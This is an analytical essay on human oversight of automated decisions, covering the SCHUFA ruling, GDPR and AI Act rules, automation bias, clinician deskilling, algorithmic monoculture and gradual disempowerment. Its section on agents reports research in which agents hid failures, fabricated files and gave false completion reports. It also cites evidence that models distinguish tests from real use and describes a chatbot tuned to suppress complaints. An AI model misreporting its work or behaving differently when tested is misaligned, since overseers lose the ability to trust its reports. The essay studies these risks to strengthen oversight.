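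3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low, so the Court held that the score significantly affected the applicant.

The Court concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The Court placed the decision before the file reaches the loan officer, so the score can be an automated decision even if she examines the application carefully and in good faith.

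The Court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave the applicant unable to get an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, she could not demand one from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She could not get one from the bank either, because a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

The ruling still allows credit scoring, but an agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of the three exceptions. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German law on scoring provided one, and noted that court's serious doubts. It did not decide whether the bank's own refusal was an automated decision.

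### How strongly is "strongly"?

The Court set no percentage above which a lender draws "strongly" on a score. An overall override rate would be a poor test. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, of which 200 have a score below its threshold. Its loan officers approve 4 of these and refuse 240 of the 800 applicants with adequate scores. They override the score in 244 cases, or 24 per cent, and so look fairly independent. But an applicant with a low score has only a 2 per cent chance of a loan, which is the situation the Court described.

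But a high refusal rate for low scores does not prove that the score caused the refusals. If the officers would have refused 190 of the 200 applicants without seeing the score, because they had large debts or no income, the score made little difference. The bank could measure the score's effect by hiding it from its officers in a random half of cases, as Dane County did with its bail assessments. The Court did not need such evidence because it accepted the Wiesbaden court's account of how banks behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. Another agency could still argue that its customers use its scores differently.

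The judgment also concerned two separate organisations, while a benefit office may run its own model. The gap that worried the Court is smaller then, because the office that signs the refusal can also find out how the score was produced. But it would be strange if an office could avoid Article 22 by producing the score itself. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the ruling broadly. On their reading, Article 22 applies if the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise.

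According to the project page *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem*, from the FernUniversität in Hagen, Article 22 does not cover systems that support a human decision. Since the SCHUFA ruling, that is true only if the person does more than follow the system.

### An explanation that the applicant can use

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court ruled on how much this covers in a second case, C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost her €10 a month, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*.

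In February 2025, the Court held that a company's explanation of an automated decision must enable the person affected to understand and challenge it, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", as the judgment is quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used and how. A complex formula is not enough, but the company could explain how much the result would have changed with different data. If the company believes that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

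"Income, high weight" would not meet this standard for the benefit claimant whose file contains another man's wages. He needs to know that the model counted wages from a particular employer, so that he can reply that he never worked there. He may be better placed than the caseworker to notice the error, and he has more than 72 seconds to look for it.

The right to have the model explained is clearest for automated decisions. If the office shows that the caseworker was meaningfully involved, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies, and the claimant may lose that right. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by entitling people to an explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision, even if a person made it.

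### The attempt to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the *Digital Omnibus*, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Under the proposal, an organisation could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, a loan applicant can object that a bank doesn't need to automate its refusals because it could employ loan officers.

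Supporters see the change as a clarification, but Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, of the digital-rights network EDRi, objected in an interview with Vorniceanu (*The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, 2026) that automation could become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it. Her objection is strong, because a lender that dismissed all its loan officers would make automation indispensable to its service and so create its own exception.

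The Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22 may not survive. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text among the member states appeared to have dropped them. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that a later draft again stated that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions.

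The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the member states and Parliament agree on a new text, Article 22 applies as it stands.

### What the AI Act asks of builders and users

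The AI Act applies its strictest rules to *high-risk* systems, which include many that assess benefit claims or people's creditworthiness. It divides responsibility for oversight between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

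Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements overlap with the conditions for meaningful control, but they don't explicitly include time. A deployer could train a caseworker well, give her full authority to override the system, and still hand her 400 files a day. "Support" could be read to include enough time, and a regulator or court should read it that way.

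The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that score benefit claims, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported in spring 2026 that the Parliament and the member states both wanted these fixed dates. The EU adopted the change on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

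### Awareness in the wrong place

The Act expressly requires only the provider to make people aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that this is the wrong party, or at least only one of the right ones. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the training and whether staff get into trouble for disagreeing, all of which can affect the bias. They argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that the deployer's duty to train and support staff also covers automation bias.

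Laux and Ruschemeier also expect many providers to treat the duty as one of simply notifying users. A provider could add a warning to the manual that users may rely on the system too much, and do nothing more. In experiments, such warnings have worked only sometimes. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider that never tests whether its measures work has not met the requirement.

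Proving a breach would be difficult. A single wrong refusal doesn't show that the caseworker was biased, since she might have made the same mistake without the system. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look for signs in the system's records, such as the time spent on each decision. A log showing that a caseworker approved 50 refusals in ten minutes, an average of 12 seconds each, would be evidence that doesn't depend on knowing what she was thinking.

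A court may also be unable to say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system that its provider considers fair if it selects women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men. From ten men and ten women, the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's standard. But picking one more woman would make the rates equal, and EU discrimination law doesn't rely on the 80 per cent threshold. A reviewer who accepted the list might have been biased or might have judged sensibly.

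Planting files that contain errors would solve part of this problem, because the office knows the right answer to each one. If a caseworker catches 80 per cent of wrong refusals proposed by a colleague but only 20 per cent of the same mistakes proposed by the model, that is good evidence of automation bias. However, claimants could use the results against the office, which gives it a reason not to test. Regulators could weaken that reason by requiring every deployer to test, or by treating a poor result more leniently if the office acts on it.

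Providers can exempt a system in a high-risk field from the Act's high-risk rules if they judge that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too much on a system that is meant only to support them. They are right about the general danger, but a system in these fields that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk, so the provider of a model that scores benefit claimants couldn't claim the exemption.

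There is also a good case for the Act's cautious wording, because researchers still disagree about what causes automation bias, and requiring one remedy in every sector could do harm. If the Act had required everyone to decide before seeing the machine's output, it would have imposed a safeguard that failed to help physicians classify heart sounds. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that the right measures depend on the context. They propose that the Act's forthcoming technical standards refer to the current state of research, which would let the requirements change with the evidence.

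They also offer a possible reason why the Act names automation bias but not algorithm aversion. Legislators may prefer a person who wrongly rejects a machine's output to one who wrongly accepts it, because the first keeps the decision in human hands. This preference is defensible, but it can harm the people affected by the decision. If a suspicious caseworker blocks a correct payment, the claimant is no better off than if the machine had made the mistake.

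Laux and Ruschemeier point out that an organisation can comply with the AI Act and still break the GDPR. Suppose a benefit office trains its staff about automation bias and gives them full authority to override the model, but they still refuse 98 per cent of the claims it flags. The office may have met its duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, but on a broad reading of SCHUFA the flag could be an automated decision under the GDPR.

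### Britain and two American states

British law used to have the same Article 22. The regulator's guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, said it applied only where there was "no human involvement". The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is no *meaningful* human involvement in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

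The British test is clearer than the European one, but it matters less. The EU prohibits significant automated decisions unless an exception applies, while Britain generally allows them if the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Britain sets tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender can openly automate a loan decision, so it has less reason to employ someone merely to click "approve". Applicants can still ask for a person to intervene, but only after they have been refused.

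Whether British courts will follow SCHUFA is uncertain. In *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the barristers' chambers Cloisters thought they would and should, but it was commenting on the old British law. The new reference to profiling gives judges a reason to look at how much of the decision the score had already determined.

Two American states regulate insurers' decisions to refuse medical care. A California law in force since January 2025 bars an insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients.

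Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, using independent medical judgment and not relying solely on recommendations from any other source. This covers recommendations from a junior colleague as well as from a machine, which is sensible because a doctor who signs without reading adds nothing to the decision in either case.

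These laws come closest to specifying what the person who signs must do. They would clearly prohibit denying claims in batches at one a second, as alleged against Cigna. They would do less about a target like the one alleged in the nH Predict lawsuit, because a doctor could read every file, consider every circumstance and still shorten a stay because her employer expected it. The ban on relying "solely" on software is also easy to satisfy, since a doctor can give the software's recommendation nearly all the weight without violating it. Federal law also shields Medicare Advantage plans, such as the one in the nH Predict lawsuit, from most state insurance rules.

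### Who takes the blame

When a decision goes wrong, the person who signed it is usually the easiest to identify. Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone". Her examples come from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

A later case shows how the law can divide blame between a driver and a company. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about its drivers' complacency. The software never correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's original emergency braking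 to switch off whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez could have watched the road, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had assigned one person to monitor a machine that rarely required intervention, a dull task that people are known to do badly. A caseworker with 72 seconds per file has even less control. To check all 400 files properly, at ten minutes each, the office would need more than eight caseworkers. If it employs only one, it saves more than seven salaries, and if it disciplines her when a wrong refusal comes to light, she bears the consequences of the understaffing.

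A person who bears no responsibility has less reason to check, and claimants need someone to answer for their case, but the law can hold the organisation liable without excusing negligence by the person who signs. The AI Act already allows providers and deployers to be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaching their oversight duties. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, also treat software as a product, so its maker can be liable for a defect without having been negligent. These rules cover injury and damage to property, but not the loss from a refused loan or benefit.

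An employer can still discipline or dismiss someone for a mistake that its own targets made likely. The principle that responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control what happens suggests that, before punishing the caseworker, the office should have to show that she had the time and evidence to notice the error.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms, and argued in 2022 that such policies can do harm. He found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial tools. If critics object that a risk score is inaccurate, the agency can answer that an official makes the final decision. If the official then follows the score, the harm that critics predicted still occurs,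 and the official has to explain it. SCHUFA defended itself similarly by saying that its partners made the decisions.

Green proposed moving from human to institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve that justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the tool. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the same approach to remedy the Act's reliance on people who take shortcuts.

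Officials do sometimes correct a tool's errors, however. Call screeners in Allegheny County partly made up for wrong scores, and the judge in Dane County seems to have made better decisions than the assessment would have made alone. Abolishing the duty of oversight would remove these corrections, and agencies might keep using the tools anyway. The AI Act also has separate requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management, so it doesn't rely on oversight alone. And a person can listen to a claimant's explanation or grant an exception, which may help the claimant in ways that have little to do with accuracy.

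These replies are good reasons to keep human oversight, but they don't address Green's point about evidence. An agency that relies on its staff to catch a tool's errors should have to show that the staff catch them. Laux and Ruschemeier consider testing every oversight scheme for automation bias but expect legislators to find it too expensive. A small test would often be enough. Before introducing its profiles, the Polish government could have given 50 clerks 20 old cases each, with some profiles deliberately wrong, and counted how many of the wrong profiles they corrected. If the clerks had changed fewer than one profile in 100, as they later did in practice, the government could not have presented their power to change a profile as a safeguard.

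## Can people lose control gradually while each decision stays formally theirs?

A benefit office could gradually lose control of its decisions while its caseworkers still formally make every one. Suppose that in the first year with a model, caseworkers check a quarter of the files and correct most of the mistakes they find. Ten years later, caseworkers still sign every letter, but the staff who learned the job without the model have retired, another program writes the monthly error report, the neighbouring offices have all bought the same model, and the budget assumes that each caseworker handles 400 files a day.

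Some writers fear that whole societies could lose control in this way. They argue that people lose skills they no longer practise, that the evidence people use to check machines increasingly comes from machines, that institutions with similar models make the same mistakes, and that anyone who slows down to check falls behind competitors. Any of these claims could be true without the others. Researchers have measured unaided skill in hospitals, but the claim about competition rests almost entirely on reasoning.

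### Skills that people no longer practise

Lisanne Bainbridge studied people who controlled industrial processes. Her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" pointed out that designers automate most of the work and leave operators with whatever they could not automate, plus the tiring job of watching the machine. Operators no longer practise by doing the work, yet have to step in on the rare occasions when it matters most, so they need more training than before.

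A caseworker who assesses 48 claims a day by hand has about 10,000 a year to learn from. If a model handles the ordinary claims and she fully assesses only the strangest, one a day, she has about 220 a year.

The best-known evidence that experienced professionals do worse after using AI comes from four Polish endoscopy centres. Endoscopists use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It was on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did many examinations unaided. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

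The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of unaided examinations (145 of 648) afterwards. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Nobody randomised the patients between the two periods, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. A heavier workload is harder to rule out as a cause. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The true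 rise was probably larger, because the second figure leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to waiting for a box on the screen may search less actively on a day without the boxes. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall, but these are rare, so the study could easily have missed a change.

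A Norwegian trial tested what happens once the AI is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
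|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect seen in the Polish doctors may be temporary, since those doctors were still using AI on other days. A temporary effect would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

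The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian margin of error is consistent with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI had also made no clear difference to these doctors' results while it was on, so they may have paid it little attention and had little to unlearn. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also ran for years, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

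Other evidence is mixed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. Some of Vicente and Matute's participants kept making the AI's error after they lost its advice, but they had learned that error from the AI rather than forgotten how to do the task.

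There is some evidence that professionals who regularly use AI do worse when they work without it, but little evidence that the loss lasts. Even a temporary loss matters for someone who must take over when the machine fails, because she has to do so that same day.

This loss of skill could also make AI look better than it is. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a doctor found adenomas in 28 per cent of examinations before she started using AI, and now finds them in 30 per cent with it and 22 per cent without it. A trial comparing her aided and unaided examinations would show a gain of eight percentage points, although her aided rate is only two points above her original rate.

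### Good reports from a worsening office

Even a highly skilled caseworker can correct only the errors that the evidence reveals. In *What failure looks like*, an influential essay on AI risk, Paul Christiano (2019) distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. For example, reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime. Machine learning helps far more with the measurable goal, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever improve the crime figure. The figure then gradually stops tracking what people wanted it to measure.

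Suppose a benefit office uses a model to assess claims and refuses 10,000 a year, 1,000 of them wrongly, and 300 of the wrongly refused claimants complain. The office asks a supplier to reduce complaints. The supplier installs a chatbot to explain refusals, tests thousands of wordings and keeps the ones that lead to the fewest complaints. These wordings are sympathetic and very certain, so people with good cases give up. The next year the model's wrong refusals double to 2,000, but only 150 claimants complain. An automated report correctly shows the manager that complaints have halved.

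The caseworkers still sign every refusal, and the manager reads every report. To discover the problem, she needs evidence that neither the chatbot nor the reporting program has influenced. If someone investigated 200 randomly chosen refusals from scratch each year, calling claimants and employers, they would find about 20 wrong refusals in the first year and 40 in the second.

Misleading targets are much older than AI, as Robodebt's rewards for volume over accuracy showed. Christiano makes the more ambitious claim that people will eventually be unable to fix them. In his account, people at first notice that a measure has gone wrong and improve it. As the system grows more complicated, finding the faults becomes too hard for people to do unaided, so they hand that job to machines too, and it gets its own measures. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

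This last part is conjecture, and Christiano does not consider it the most likely future. In the discussion below the essay, he wrote that in his median outcome people solve the underlying problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman objected that the in-between states would be unstable. He argued that people whose AI was fairly trustworthy would use it to reverse the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose nearly everything. If Shulman is right, a long period of slow, unnoticed decline is less likely than either recovery or collapse.

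In weather forecasting, machines could take over checking as well as prediction. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (Dueben, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a plausible future in which machine learning is central to the quality control of observations, and AI agents write and test much of the forecasting software. People would need to understand fewer layers of the code and would rely more on automated tests.

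A hurricane specialist now uses aircraft measurements to correct a model. If a quality-control program had learned from the same past weather as the model, it might discard a surprising measurement as an instrument fault. The specialist would then see observations that agreed with the forecast, much as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* saw several displays that all took their position from one receiver. A large forecast error would still be obvious within days, when the hurricane came ashore, but there is no such evidence of the error when a claimant is wrongly refused and gives up.

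### Five lenders and one model

A second institution can be a useful check on the first, unless both use the same model. *Algorithmic monoculture* is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on very similar ones. Suppose 100,000 creditworthy people each apply to five lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 10 per cent of them:

| | Five models with unrelated errors | The same model at all five |
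|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in total | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| People whom no lender refuses | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| People whom all five refuse | 1 | 10,000 |

Each lender has the same error rate in both cases, so none would notice a difference in its own figures. But with the shared model, one creditworthy person in ten can't borrow from any of the five.

Lenders that share a model also lose evidence about which refusals were mistakes. When their models differ, a loan officer may learn that a rival accepted an applicant she had refused and that the loan went well. When they all use one model, they refuse the same people, and nobody finds out whether those people would have repaid. If an applicant correctly objects that she isn't a risk, the four other refusals count against her because they look like independent opinions.

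Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that firms can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what any of them used before. This can happen without a sudden shock. How much it happens in practice depends on how similar the firms' errors are. Different companies' models may make similar errors because they share training data, while one supplier's model may behave differently at two banks that have adjusted it to their own customers. The British survey of financial firms measured how concentrated the supply of models is, but not how often those models err together.

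Shared models also have advantages. Five lenders that share one model can test it more thoroughly than they could test five separate models, and a correction reaches every customer at once. Sharing a model is most dangerous when nobody outside the group is looking for errors.

Christiano also describes a much worse case, a "correlated automation failure", in which a local shock makes a few automated systems fail. Their failure changes conditions for other systems, which then fail too because they face situations unlike those they were trained on. Forced selling by funds with similar risk models would be a small example of this. The idea that such failures could spread through a whole society beyond recovery is speculation, and Christiano's version also depends on systems that seek influence for themselves.

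### When rivals do not stop to check

An office that saw all these dangers could keep its experts, collect its own evidence and choose an unusual model. But Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition would put organisations that took such precautions at a disadvantage, because companies that kept strict human oversight would be slower and more expensive than those that gave it up. Firms and workers would also invest less in skills they expected machines to take over, so fewer people might be able to check the machines' work even before the machines were ready to do the job.

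Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes, labour and military service has to keep them fairly healthy, educated and willing. The researchers compare a government that could rely on AI instead to one that lives on oil revenue, and oil-funded governments have often been less responsive to their citizens.

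Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue while mattering less. Politicians would still pass the laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. Losing control in one area would make it harder to resist losing it in another, because companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could use the money to influence the rules. They distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but have less and less control, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs.

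How strongly competition pushes firms to stop checking, however, depends heavily on who pays for mistakes. Suppose two insurers each handle a million claims a year, and only one runs the ten-minute check, which costs £5 and prevents an average of £15 of harm. If the harm falls on customers who can't tell which insurer checks, the careful insurer spends £5 million more a year and gains nothing. If the law makes insurers pay for the harm, the careless insurer saves £5 million on checks but pays £15 million for the harm they would have prevented.

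Kulveit and colleagues would answer that rules tend to lag behind the technology and that the companies concerned would lobby against them. Both are common. But the Chinese lender brought back its loan officers, partly to reach borrowers its model had little data on. Where people add something that customers or owners value, competition can favour keeping them. As models improve, such cases may become rarer, and reviewers paid for accuracy will have less incentive to check the models' output.

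*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. The objection is strongest against the absolute version, in which many people can no longer afford food or electricity. Such a society would probably have unrest, failing supply chains and hostile governments, any of which might halt the progress the scenario needs. The objection is weaker against the relative version, in which the economy keeps growing and most people have no urgent reason to complain.

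The claim that competition leads to disempowerment is the least tested of the four. Kulveit and colleagues draw on economic history and on the behaviour of oil states, but no country has yet depended on AI labour, so they can offer only analogies for the most important step.

### Agents that report on their own work

A model that scores a claim gives the caseworker one output to judge, whereas an *agent* carries out a whole task and chooses the steps as it goes. If an office asks an agent to clear 400 claims and each takes 15 steps, such as requesting a wage record or writing to the claimant, the agent will take 6,000 steps. A caseworker would have less than five seconds per step to approve them all in an eight-hour day, so in practice she will read the agent's report instead.

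*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects evidence on how people supervise agents today. Users who face one approval request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They may also become too unfamiliar with the code to fix simple faults.

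The agent's report may be false. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that ran into obstacles concealed their failure by giving unsupported results, substituting one source for another or fabricating files. In the benefit office, if 30 employers did not reply, the agent might fill in last year's wages and report that it had confirmed all 400. A caseworker using a scoring model at least has a file that someone else compiled, whereas the agent gathers the evidence, makes the decision and writes the account of both.

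Training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that a system has done well. A tired overseer is quicker to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training on her approvals would produce more such summaries, which she would check even less. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop but do not demonstrate the whole loop in an agent at work. There is evidence for parts of it, such as people's preference for models that flatter them.

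Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence doesn't establish this as a general law. Much of it comes from users' own accounts and from studies of other tools, and the Norwegian doctors did not get measurably worse.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long task. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible the actions are, along with batch review and help from other AI systems. An agent would need fewer approvals as it proves reliable. This is sensible, but the evidence of reliability has to come from something other than the agent's own reports and the approvals of people who skimmed them.

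Testing before deployment isn't enough either. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous behaviour could go undetected. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving an agent an impossible task, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it admits that it can't. An agent that recognised the test might admit this there and still invent wages elsewhere.

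Checking finished work avoids that problem. Suppose the agent made up the wages in 30 of 400 claims. A caseworker who phoned the employers in 20 randomly chosen claims would have about an 80 per cent chance of checking at least one invented figure. She would need to get the employers' phone numbers from a source other than the agent.

### Relying on what nobody can check alone

People have always depended on experts and instruments they could not check. Few patients can judge a surgeon's technique, and a navigator doesn't need to know how to build a compass. If this kind of dependence were a loss of control, nobody would have had much control for centuries. A caseworker who can't recalculate a model's score depends on the model in a similar way.

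But the patient's trust is reasonable because the surgeon can be checked by people who trained elsewhere, can see how her patients fare, and have some power to stop her. The comparison with AI holds as long as such people exist. It fails if a second surgeon consults the same program as the first, and the hospital's inspectors read a report that the program wrote.

Institutions can also audit results without repeating every judgment. This is the best answer to the fear of gradual disempowerment, because an office that audits doesn't need to keep all its staff as skilled as they were. Investigating 200 files at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours, less than a week's work for one good caseworker. A large office could easily spare five times as much time.

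Each of the four claims describes a way such an audit could fail. The auditor may no longer be able to assess a claim unaided. The records she consults may come from the system she is auditing. Her office's results may look normal because other offices report the same ones. Or the office may not have the money to employ her. An office can guard against all four if it wants to.

Audits work best when the outcome becomes known whatever people decide, as with storms, and are harder when the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome, as can happen with bail. To learn how applicants rejected by a model would have repaid, a lender would have to lend to a few of them and accept some losses.

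### The cost of keeping people in practice

Refusing a better machine also does harm. If AI really raises adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points, a hospital that rejected it to protect its doctors' skills would miss adenomas in about 81 more patients per 1,000. Some of those patients would later develop cancer. Likewise, a forecaster who ignored the best hurricane model to stay independent would put people in the storm's path at greater risk.

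One compromise is to keep some work free of AI. If the hospital did a fifth of its examinations unaided, it would miss adenomas in about 16 patients per 1,000 instead of 81. The Polish results cast doubt on this remedy, because those doctors were already doing nearly half of their examinations without AI, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell. Doctors could practise on recorded examinations, which would put no patient at risk and let the hospital compare their answers with known results. A trial would have to establish whether this preserves their skill.

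For some tasks, it may be right to let people lose the skill. If a machine is much better than they are, rarely fails and has a reliable backup, keeping everyone in practice could take more time and effort than the harm it prevents would justify. People who lose the skill still need another way to notice a failure and enough time to respond.

### Is there time to adapt?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change society over decades. New methods may appear quickly, but before organisations can use those methods for important decisions, they have to rearrange their work, train people and satisfy regulators. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production. On this view, people will have time to learn where machines fail, and more of their work will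 be controlling those machines.

Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than the personal computer, and that at least 700 million use leading systems every week. This is some evidence against slow adoption in general, but it is weaker than it seems, because weekly users include people who only ask a chatbot for a recipe. That is a far smaller change than a benefit office letting an agent refuse claims. Adoption is also very uneven, and probably remains below 10 per cent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

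Mitchell and colleagues reject the comparison between AI agents and earlier tools. People learned to judge search results, but a search engine doesn't act on its results, while an agent asks its user to authorise a sequence of actions as it happens. They also cite a study in which people had weaker brain connectivity when they wrote essays with an AI's help. That finding is about people during assisted writing, so it doesn't show that they will be unable to learn to supervise an agent.

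Slow adoption helps only if someone uses the time to test how the tool affects decisions. Spanish police began relying on VioGén over a few years, which gave the ministry enough time to run a trial that hid the score from some officers, but it did not run one. A slow loss of control may also be harder to notice than a fast one, because each year's staff compare themselves with the previous year's.

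Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a simple way to track such a decline, by testing people periodically with the AI switched off:

drift = (later unaided performance − earlier unaided performance) ÷ time between the tests

If caseworkers catch 80 per cent of planted errors unaided in the first year and 68 per cent in the fourth, the drift is −4 percentage points a year. Over the same period, the office's overall accuracy might rise from 92 to 95 per cent because the model has improved, so the usual reports would show only progress. Di Santi and Florida tested their measures in a computer simulation, not on people, but an office could already measure drift this way. It would need to run the first test before introducing the model, because it can't measure the starting point afterwards.
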